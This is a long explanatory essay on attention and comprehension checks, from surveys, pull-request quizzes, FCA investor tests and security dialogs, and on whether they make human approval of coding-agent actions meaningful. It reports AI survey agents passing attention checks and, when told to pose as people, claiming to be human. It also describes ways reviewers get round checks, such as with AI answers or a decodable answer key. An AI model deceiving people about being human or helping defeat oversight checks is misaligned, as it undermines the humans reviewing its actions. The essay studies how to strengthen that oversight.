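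A one-line instruction to click on a blue circle was much easier, but about 7% of more than 1,000 students still failed it. Many people who miss an instruction in the middle of a paragraph would evidently follow a short one, so failing the sports question doesn't mean that someone is inattentive in general. People who pass the blue-circle question might still not read a paragraph.

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether failing an attention check predicts careless reading elsewhere by looking at how 213 students had answered earlier questions in the same session. In one, the students said how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. Some read that the soda would come from a fancy resort, and others that it would come from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but only if they notice where it comes from.

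| | Average offer to the resort | Average offer to the store |
|---|---|---|
| Students who passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 |
| Students who failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 |

The students who failed the check seem not to have noticed the seller, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Their offers varied so widely that the researchers couldn't show statistically that these students had reacted differently from those who passed. A questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking gave a clearer sign of carelessness. It included statements with opposite meanings, and the students who failed the check answered them less consistently.

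Hauser and colleagues note that people can pass a check and still take shortcuts on other questions. Some researchers advise against using hidden instructions to screen respondents, because other signs of carelessness have been at least as good at identifying bad data.

### What happens when researchers exclude people who fail

Excluding people who fail can change a study's conclusion. The soda experiment found no significant difference between the resort and the store among all 213 students, but a clear advantage for the resort among those who passed.

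Excluding people who fail a check can also change who is in the sample. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable differences in age or gender between those who passed and those who failed, but everyone in their sample was a student. The polling firm YouGov found that removing a line break from an attention check significantly improved the pass rate among people using small screens, probably because more of them could then see the whole instruction. Younger people and people with less education or lower incomes are more likely to answer on a phone, so a badly laid-out check could exclude too many of them.

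An approval prompt that cuts off the end of a long command could cause the same kind of failure. The reviewer would seem careless, but the fix would be to show the whole command.

Careless answers can distort researchers' measurements of what careless people are like. In the soda experiment, students who failed the check scored lower on enjoyment of effortful thinking. This difference disappeared in a second experiment that made everyone read the check's instructions before they started. The low scores may therefore have come partly from students who didn't read the questionnaire. Careless answers could also have affected the earlier finding that forcing questions work poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

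### Whether a check makes people more careful

That second experiment is the best evidence here that a check can improve attention as well as measure it. Oppenheimer and colleagues moved the sports question to the beginning and didn't let the 144 students continue until they passed it. Fifty failed at first. Of these, 35 passed on their second try, and the rest passed by their fifth.

The students who had failed at first then answered much like everyone else. They offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, a gap of $1.10, compared with 94 cents among those who passed immediately. They also spent about as long on the survey as the others. In the first experiment, students who failed had rushed, averaging 153 seconds compared with 191 for the others.

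Every student eventually got through, so the gate screened no one out. It seems to have worked by making students read. Few people would click on a question's title by chance, so reading was probably the quickest way to pass, unlike in a multiple-choice quiz with unlimited tries.

The result still depends on comparing two separate experiments. A better design would have let a random half of the students who failed continue without trying again. The soda question also requires little understanding, since a student only has to notice the words "fancy resort". A reviewer who starts reading a shell script may still not understand it.

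Hauser and Schwarz (2015) tested the effect of a check more directly. They gave people a hidden-instruction check before or after a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five minutes. People did better if they had already seen the check. In a second experiment, the check also improved people's reasoning about probability. They concluded that people learn from the check that a question may be trickier than it looks.

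The benefit did not extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 798 workers saw the sports question either before or after eight tasks that tend to bias answers in predictable ways. Some tasks tested whether people choose the first reasonable answer on a list. Another asked for opinions on an invented "Data Sharing Act" just after a question that presented data sharing either favorably or unfavorably.

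The biases were as strong after the check as before it. The surveys had an 82% to 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the check probably made no substantial difference, though it could have had a small effect that they didn't detect. The researchers analysed only people who passed, who may already have been paying attention. This could explain why their result differs from that of the gate at New York University, where the people who improved were the ones who had failed and had to go back.

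Fuller, Simmering and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of attentiveness interventions on survey data*, tested interventions closer to a comprehension check, including a factual question about the study. They also tracked mouse movements and whether people played a video of the instructions. The interventions made people somewhat more attentive but didn't seem to reduce a common distortion in surveys, in which one person's answers to different questions resemble each other merely because they come from the same questionnaire. As in several of the experiments on AI-written work, people's behaviour at the check improved more clearly than the result the researchers cared about.

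Most approval prompts look more like ordinary survey questions than brainteasers. A command such as `npm test` doesn't look tricky, so seeing a check on one command may not make reviewers read the next one more closely. A check that stops people who haven't read the current command is more likely to work. These experiments also tested only one check in one session. A first trick question may make someone suspicious, but there is no reason to assume that the fiftieth has the same effect.

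### Crowd workers who almost always pass

Hauser and colleagues report that more than 90% of MTurk workers routinely pass hidden-instruction checks, compared with 54% and 65% of students at New York University. In their view, workers pass more often because they are paid for good performance and their ratings determine what work they can get later.

Practice may help too. Researchers have used the sports question so often that a regular worker has probably seen it before and can recognise it without reading the whole paragraph. But recognition can't be the full explanation. *Attentive Turkers* (2015) compared MTurk workers with college students in three online studies. The workers were more attentive to instructions even when the checks were new, and they reacted more strongly to a very small change in a text's wording. They had apparently learned to read instructions as well as to recognise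 particular checks.

This is encouraging for comprehension checks, because it suggests people can get used to being checked and still read carefully. But MTurk workers can lose money if they fail, whereas a developer who fails a check usually just has to answer it again. It is also unclear whether the workers' attention extends to parts of a task that nobody checks.

Gold questions are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary work, but workers can identify them by sharing answers. Suppose a company has 100 gold questions and shows each worker a random 20. Ten workers who compare notes will have seen, on average, 89 between them. If the company gives each ordinary item to only two or three workers, the items that keep recurring must be gold. The group can then answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

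According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found social networks where people who take surveys for money exchange information on how to get into them and get paid. Litman also found people buying and selling MTurk worker identification numbers on Facebook. If a company planted the same dangerous command for all its developers as a test, they would probably tell each other about it in ordinary conversation, without needing a secret network.

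### AI systems that answer the checks

An attention check distinguishes people who read a survey's text from people who don't, and AI systems read all of it. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, education and income. Westwood tested the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research, nine of which tested reading comprehension. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials.

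Small models can also pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three freely available models that run on a single well-equipped computer in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*. Every time a model completed the test survey, it passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found little sign of it so far, using a detection tool from Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys. The tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific has an interest in reassuring its customers, and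 Retraction Watch notes that two of the study's authors work there. One of them also signed the reply to Westwood.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, give a better estimate because they first tried their tests on 211 people who answered in person. Five of the 12 tests caught AI agents without wrongly flagging many people, and the attention check wasn't one of them. The best test measured how respondents typed, including speed, rhythm and pasting. It flagged every agent that worked alone, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance, and none of the 211 people. On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits from MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people who answered in person.

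Far more people seem to use AI for some of their answers than to complete an entire survey. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. Asking them not to may have limited effect. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites research in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI after researchers explicitly asked them not to. A later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as copying the question into a translator.

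This kind of AI use matters most for an explanation gate, which is an open-ended question, and it is also harder to detect. When a person helped the agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the tests caught ChatGPT Atlas, one of the three products, only two-thirds of the time. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who use AI just to improve their own answers.

The writing in a survey response is an unreliable sign of whether AI produced it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognise simple uses of AI but do little better than chance when an agent imitates a whole person. Combining signs of unusual behaviour across a respondent's answers worked better, although a suitable prompt can remove any single sign. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes.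 It also found that agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but Westwood's agent, instructed to behave like a person, claimed to be human every time.

Surveys have some protection against AI-generated answers because an AI agent can cost more to run than the survey pays. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that evaded all the tests took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while a participant earned $1 for the survey. A developer who must explain a command before approving it has nearly the opposite incentive, because a short AI answer costs less than two minutes of the developer's time and the developer already has an AI system open. The explanation is therefore poor evidence that the developer understood the command, unless the software can detect who wrote it.

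Software could refuse pasted text or check how reviewers type, but they could still retype an AI's answer. The restriction would also catch people who had asked an AI to explain a script and understood the explanation.

### Which check is closest to approving an action

Each kind of check has a counterpart in an approval prompt. Suppose a developer has asked an agent to delete the local copies of some old branches and leave the server alone:

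| Kind of check | Version for an approval prompt | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A line in the description tells the reviewer to click on the title before approving | Reading the description |
| Visible instruction | "Type the name of the first branch to continue" | Finding and copying a name |
| Comprehension question | "Where will this command delete the branches?" | Understanding the command |
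| Gold question | A planted command that would delete the branches from the server | Refusing the command |

The gold question is closest to real approval because the reviewer makes the same decision, on the same screen, as for any other command. A reviewer can pass the first two checks without thinking about what the command will do. The comprehension question is better, but a reviewer can correctly answer "on the server" and still approve the command. To pass the gold question, they have to see that deleting from the server isn't what the developer asked for.

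That makes it a test of judgment, provided the right decision is beyond dispute. In the earlier example, "clean up old branches" could have meant either set of copies, so it would make a bad gold question. The instruction "Leave the server alone" is unambiguous. Planted actions, which are gold questions for reviewers, can therefore be ordinary commands that clearly contradict the request, and don't have to be blatantly destructive. An organisation also needs harmless gold questions to count false blocks.

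A gold question can't show whether the reviewer had help. Someone who asks an AI whether a planted command is safe and follows its advice will pass. If the organisation only wants harmful commands stopped, that may be good enough. But if it wants a person's judgment to catch what an AI misses, the score could be badly misleading, because the reviewer's AI may miss the same problems as the automated check that already let the command through.

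## How people pass a check without understanding

People pass comprehension checks without understanding the action by guessing, copying the prompt's words back, spotting patterns in the answers, or typing whatever closes the window. The newest way is to get an AI to answer. Some of this is cheating, and some is a sensible way to save effort on prompts that are nearly always safe.

### Quizzes that block a code change

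Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programming used to have a built-in comprehension check, because programmers couldn't successfully change code they didn't understand. Now an AI can write a change that passes every automated test, and the person who accepts it may wrongly believe they understand it.

Several developers have tried to fill this gap with quizzes on pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which someone usually reviews before merging it into the project's main version.

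In July 2025 a developer called dkamm released a quiz for projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. As dkamm explains in *PR Quiz*, when a reviewer approves a pull request, an AI model reads the changes and writes multiple-choice questions. The merge stays blocked until the reviewer passes. By default, reviewers get three attempts and ten minutes, and changes of fewer than 100 lines need no quiz.

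The 100-line threshold is a poor measure of danger. In the earlier example, one added line made `npm test` empty a database, and that line wouldn't trigger a quiz. Someone could also split a large change into small ones to avoid the quiz. The limit on attempts may be weak too. Every approval starts the quiz, so a reviewer who runs out of attempts can presumably approve again and get a new quiz.

Commit Comprehension Gate quizzes the developer who wrote a change. IslandBytes, in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, describes how Anthropic's Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, which the software posts as a comment on the pull request. The developer replies with their answers, and a simple program compares these with Claude's answer key. All three must be right, but the developer can try as often as they like. The questions stay the same until someone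 adds new code, so anyone who keeps guessing will eventually pass.

People may not need to guess, because the answer key is in the same comment as the questions. IslandBytes wanted to avoid running a database, so the software stores the key there as hidden text in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. Anyone who opens the comment's source can decode it in seconds without a password. A coding agent that fetches the comment would normally receive the hidden text too. IslandBytes claims that bots can't satisfy the gate because only the author's account may answer, but this rule only establishes which account posted the answers. Encrypting the key would fix the leak but still allow unlimited retries.

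The website of a third tool, sphinx-ci, gives sample questions. In one, a change lowers the default number of retries from 3 to 0, and the developer must predict what happens to existing users, which requires knowing how the program uses the setting. In another, a change adds a new way into the software without authentication, and the developer must say what the risk is. This question already reveals the flaw, so a developer could answer it without opening the code, and a one-line warning would be just as useful.

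When dkamm announced PR Quiz in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, several people immediately suggested having an AI answer the questions. Another person pointed out that a developer could submit a change that removes the quiz. Someone replied that a project could close that loophole by requiring human review of any change to the quiz's own files.

Commenters also asked what happens when the AI's answer to its own question is wrong. A developer who understands the code could then pass only by giving an answer they know is false. One commenter described a 2019 research project that avoided this by checking programmers' answers with program analysis, software that works out facts about code directly. This is more reliable than an AI's answer key but works only for questions the software can settle.

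The documentation for these tools contains no evidence that the quizzes reduce bugs or lead anyone to reject a change. The closest thing to a result is dkamm's impression, from limited testing, that more expensive reasoning models write better questions. One commenter gave anecdotal evidence of the problem the quizzes are meant to solve. The commenter's company found a bug in code written by an employee it had laid off, and neither of the people who had approved the code could explain what it did.

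### Projects that expect contributors to explain their code

LLVM, a large open-source project that makes tools for translating code into a form computers can run, relies on people to ask the questions. Its policy lets contributors use any AI tool but requires them to read and review everything the tool writes before they ask anyone else to. They should also be able to answer questions about the work during review. The wording was still under discussion in January 2026, when Kleckner mentioned positive feedback from the project's council in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026).

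A human questioner has some advantages over a quiz. They can ask about whatever looks odd in this particular change and follow up on a vague answer. The contributor can't learn the questions in advance or work out the answer from a list of options.

Reviewers usually ask their questions in writing, so a contributor can pass them to an AI and paste back the reply. LLVM's policy discourages this because it "doesn't help anyone grow", but enforcement depends on a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) suspecting that something is wrong. The maintainer can then ask the contributor to justify the change, and moderators can lock the conversation if it doesn't improve. LLVM gives no figures on how often this happens or whether the code has got better.

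### Knowledge tests for investors

Before a British financial firm lets an ordinary customer buy certain high-risk investments, such as peer-to-peer loans or cryptoassets, it must assess whether the customer knows enough to understand the risks. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lets firms design the test but restricts retakes. A customer who fails must get different questions next time, and after two failures in a row must wait at least 24 hours before trying again.

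These rules could make guessing impractical. If the questions change every time and people get one attempt a day after the first two, someone with a 1 in 64 chance of guessing their way through, as in the earlier quiz example, would need about two months on average to pass.

The FCA's *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments* (2023), a review of 13 firms, found that parts of the tests some firms gave customers seemed designed to make sure they passed. One test offered three answers in a pattern such as true, true, false, and the odd one out was always correct. In another, the correct answer was always much longer than the others. Some firms reused the same questions in retakes and only shuffled the answers. The review also criticised firms that had no reliable way of dealing with customers who contacted them for the answers or to get around a lockout.

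The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) found problems with the tests cryptoasset firms used to check customers' understanding. In some tests, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared. Others gave customers points just for saying they knew a lot. Most firms let customers pass with at least one wrong answer, even if the mistake showed that they had misunderstood a basic risk.

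Some of these firms also coached customers through the separate step of declaring their income or assets to show what kind of investor they are. If a customer entered a figure outside the permitted range, a message encouraged them to change it, and the software did not record the original figure.

Firms earn money when customers pass, which probably explains some of this. A company that sells a coding agent has a similar incentive, because it wants customers to find the agent quick and pleasant to use. An organisation that wants comprehension checks to work should therefore be wary of letting the agent's vendor write the questions and set the pass mark.

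The FCA's examples of good practice would mostly carry over to approval prompts:

- Give every question at least three plausible answers.
- Draw one question from each important topic, so that a random selection can't miss one. For a shell command, the topics might be what it deletes, what it sends elsewhere and whether anyone can undo it.
- Make some questions compulsory, so that nobody can pass while misunderstanding the main danger.
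- After a failure, name the topic the person got wrong but not the answer.
- Limit the total number of attempts.

Firms already use all of these, but the reviews examined only how firms ran the tests, so they don't show that better tests led to better investments. The day-long lockout would be impractical for most agent actions, though sending the action to a colleague after two failures would have a similar effect.

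The FCA also objects to questions that teach, because it wants the test to keep out people who don't already understand the risks. A comprehension check for agent actions can reasonably both teach reviewers and test them. But if the question gives away the answer, as in the sphinx-ci example, a correct reply isn't evidence that the reviewer understood anything beforehand.

### Students who exploit the software's hints

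Researchers have studied this behaviour most closely in schools. Tutoring software gives hints and shows whether an answer is right, and some students use these features to get through the exercises without thinking. They ask for hints until the software gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 until one is accepted. Researchers call this "gaming the system", which differs from cheating because it breaks no rule.

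In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who were using software that taught them to draw scatterplots. Observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, about eight times on average. Students spent 3% of their time gaming the software, and 24% of them did it at least once.

The eight students who gamed most often averaged 44% on a test afterwards, compared with 78% for the 53 students whom nobody saw gaming. Part of this gap existed from the start, because all eight had scored 17% or less on a test beforehand. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 students who had started equally low but hadn't gamed. Those students averaged 68% at the end. With so few frequent gamers, chance could still explain the 24-point gap. Across all 70 students, though, those who gamed more tended to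 have lower final scores, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier test results. Chatting and staring into space had no significant link to final scores.

The study can't establish that gaming caused the poor results, since students who were struggling for other reasons may have gamed more. But the students who gamed most were among those who knew least, and they were the ones the exercises were meant to help. If reviewers behave the same way, an easily gamed comprehension check would probably let through many reviewers who don't understand the action they are approving.

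*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* notes that gaming the system is more strongly associated with frustration than with general disengagement, so laziness may not be the main reason for it. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a year-long study of 22 algebra lessons in which features of the software explained more of the variation in gaming than students' characteristics did. Students gamed more in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous or unclear. A vague AI-written question about a command could similarly lead a conscientious reviewer to try each answer in turn.

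According to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*, Baker found that software could halve the frequency of gaming by giving students work on the material they had gamed through. Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System* lists other responses Baker recommends, including alerting the teacher and explaining to students why gaming harms their learning.

The software around an agent could look for the same signs, such as three answers in four seconds or a run of wrong answers in order. It could then ask a new question about the same danger or send the action to someone else. This is only a proposal so far, and the result from tutoring software concerns how often students gamed the system, not how much they understood.

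### Typing out the key fact

The simplest explanation a reviewer can give is a copy of the prompt. Most of the rejected explanations in Sankaranarayanan's programming experiment only restated the code or repeated its names. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when software requires users only to copy text.

Researchers paid people to review online games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, seemed to need a browser add-on from Microsoft. A fake Windows security dialog asked whether to install it. Some people saw Microsoft as the publisher, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the software might be malicious.

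Some versions of the dialog disabled the install option until the person retyped the publisher's name with pasting switched off, traced the name with the mouse, or waited about five seconds while a yellow highlight spread to it.

| | Refused the fake publisher's software | Refused the real publisher's software |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% |
| Trace the name | 64% | 44% |
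| Highlight and wait | 69% | 40% |

Retyping raised the catch rate by about 29 percentage points and the false-block rate by only 4, so it made people better at telling the two cases apart. But the highlight and pause worked just as well and required less of people. Tracing the name on its own didn't produce a statistically significant improvement over the ordinary dialog.

Thirty-one people still passed the check by retyping the fake name, and installed the software. Shortly afterwards, eight of them couldn't pick the name out of a list, so they had copied it letter by letter without taking it in. The other 23 identified the name correctly, so they had paid attention but made a mistake in judgment. People who did the same in pilot tests often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

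A second experiment shows that the same requirement can do harm. A game asked for permission either to store a harmless cookie or to read every file on the computer. Having to retype the permission raised refusals of the dangerous request from 49% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of the cookie from 43% to 77%. These figures are imprecise because fewer than 60 people had to retype anything, but many people seem to have given up because typing was a nuisance. A trial that counted only the dangerous requests would have made retyping look highly effective.

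The third experiment tested people who had grown used to a pop-up. They had to click "yes" on as many identical pop-ups as they could in five minutes. Each one contained an unimportant line of text, such as the number of pop-ups dismissed so far. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Of the people with ordinary pop-ups, 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 74% of those who had to retype the line.

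That is a large improvement, but the remaining 26% still pressed "yes" after being required to type out an instruction to press "no". Although one participant reported carrying on for fun, copying the sentence apparently wasn't enough to make most of the others understand it. An explanation gate that accepts a restatement would let through people who made some effort but didn't understand.

The obvious countermeasure is a question that people can't answer by copying. If the dialog had included the question "Which company will be able to control your computer?" with no name to copy, people would have had to find the publisher and think about what it meant. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues didn't test such a question. Most of the evidence for prediction questions still comes from education, and that evidence is limited.

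### Whether forced attention survives repetition

Habituation could undo these gains if people learn to copy or trace without reading. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the pop-up experiment with different numbers of pop-ups before the change. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues reran part of it with the original software. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

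| | After 1 pop-up | After 20 pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog, 2014 | 47% | 21% |
| Trace the text, 2014 | 58% | 55% |
| Ordinary dialog, 2019 | 28% | 15% |
| Trace the text, 2019 | 55% | 37% |

In 2014, people who had to trace the text noticed the change about as often after 20 pop-ups as after one. Retyping also remained effective. When Busse and colleagues retested tracing in 2019, it still worked better than the ordinary dialog, but its success rate fell by 18 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't retest retyping.

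Tracing did better in their main experiment, which had 1,236 participants. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those from an unknown sender. With an ordinary dialog, people who had first seen 20 safe messages made wrong choices about 16 percentage points more often than those who had first seen one. With tracing, there was almost no increase. The two results may differ because participants in the main experiment knew from the start which messages to reject, so they had a reason to keep looking at the text.

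All of these experiments lasted a few minutes, and dealing with the dialogs was the participants' main task. Twenty pop-ups is a small number compared with the hundred or more approval prompts a developer may see in a day. The results are encouraging for forced attention, but they don't show whether it still works after a month.

A longer study tested a different countermeasure, changing how a warning looks. Researchers led by Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and Jeff Jenkins used brain scans, eye tracking and a field study, and followed some participants for a week. People paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. According to the BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. Changing the look of an approval prompt would be easy and take no effort from the reviewer.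 But it can only make reviewers look at the prompt, and they may still not understand it.

### Answers that only close the window

Software often asks people for facts it can't check, and people often answer falsely. *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) offers two explanations. A person who wants to open an email attachment may treat the questions as a formality and give whatever answer lets them open it. Or they may have given the same true answer so often that they give it automatically, even when it is false.

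Requiring a typed reason has the same weakness if nobody reads the reasons. People can pass by typing "needed for work" whether or not it's true, and a few random letters may work just as well.

Villamarín Salomón built an email program that prompted users to say why they wanted to open a risky attachment. It shuffled the answers each time so that people couldn't click the same spot from habit, and it briefly disabled the final option to open the file. He then asked people to play an office worker with ten new emails. The job required two of the attachments, and the other eight carried risks the worker had no good reason to take.

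In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (2007), Brustoloni and Villamarín Salomón report that people accepted significantly fewer unjustified risks with these dialogs than with ordinary ones. They found no significant effect on how often people accepted risks they needed to take. So the extra effort didn't seem to deter people from doing their work, although a small trial could easily miss such an effect.

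The benefit may be smaller than the experiment suggests. In the dissertation's version of the experiment, everyone used the ordinary dialogs first, and by the second round they may have guessed that the study was about security. The dissertation also reports that people accepted fewer unjustified risks once they had learned how much effort the new dialogs required. Some may have given up on an attachment because opening it was tedious, without thinking any harder about whether it was safe.

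### When not reading is reasonable

A reviewer who decodes a hidden answer key knows that they are defeating the check, but one who approves the hundredth `npm test` of the week without reading it may be making a sensible choice. The developer in the earlier example sees 200 prompts a day and one harmful command a month. If reading each prompt properly takes ten seconds, reading them all would take about 11 hours a month. If careful reading led the developer to refuse 60% of harmful commands, they would spend about 18 hours reading for each harmful command refused.

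Spending 18 hours is worthwhile to prevent the loss of a production database, but not to avoid a morning's repairs. Even a large loss may fall mainly on customers or an employer, in which case the developer has little personal reason to spend that time.

LLVM adopted its policy in response to the same imbalance. A contributor who submits AI-written code without understanding it saves time but takes up the time of the maintainers who review it. The project calls these contributions "extractive" and says that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review.

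People are more careful when the loss would be their own. Some participants in the main experiment by Busse and colleagues earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted one from the unknown sender. They made wrong choices 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people who had no money at stake. One of the Hacker News commenters said that engineers at their workplace reviewed code carefully only if bugs could affect their bonus or job.

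Fining developers for bad approvals would probably be a mistake, though. Refusing a message in the experiment never reduced a participant's earnings, whereas a developer who refuses everything gets no work done. People who fear punishment may also hide their mistakes. An organisation can more safely make reading worth the developer's time by removing harmless prompts. If one prompt in 50 were harmful, a developer who spent the same ten seconds reading each prompt would spend about 14 minutes for each harmful command stopped.

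Treating all reviewers as potential cheats could also backfire. Bans on pasting, shorter time limits and stricter marking make the check harder for honest reviewers too. Someone who was skipping prompts to save time may switch them off instead.

### Random checks and human follow-up

Checking a random one in 20 prompts would cut the time spent on checks for 100 prompts from the earlier estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes a day to 10 minutes, but 95% of harmful actions would arrive without a check. Random checks can protect against those only if the possibility of being checked makes reviewers read every prompt.

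If the question appears along with the approval prompt, reviewers can skip reading any prompt that doesn't have one. If it appears after they click "approve" but before the action runs, they have to decide whether to read without knowing if a question will follow. Failing must also have a consequence, such as having to review the last few approvals again. Otherwise, reviewers can wait for a question and then go back to read. Crowd workers, whose pay and future work depend on passing checks, seem to read instructions carefully even when the checks are new to them. But none of the studies described here compared random checks with constant ones.

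In a second version of the email program, Brustoloni and Villamarín Salomón warned users that their answers would go to auditors, who could suspend them from the program for unjustified answers. People accepted significantly fewer unjustified risks than they did when the program only shuffled answers and added delays. Villamarín Salomón later studied suspensions and other penalties in more detail, but some groups had only seven or eight people.

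Busse and colleagues consider such audits too much work for most settings. The objection is fair if someone has to read every answer, but less fair if the audits cover only a few high-risk approvals. If ten developers each explained five such approvals a week, a colleague could follow up on one in ten with five short conversations.

The follow-up should be a conversation, because a developer can answer a written question by pasting in an AI's reply, as some LLVM contributors do. A developer who is asked in person what would have happened to the backups has to know the answer or admit that they don't. The action has usually run by then, so the conversation can only give the developer a reason to understand the next one.
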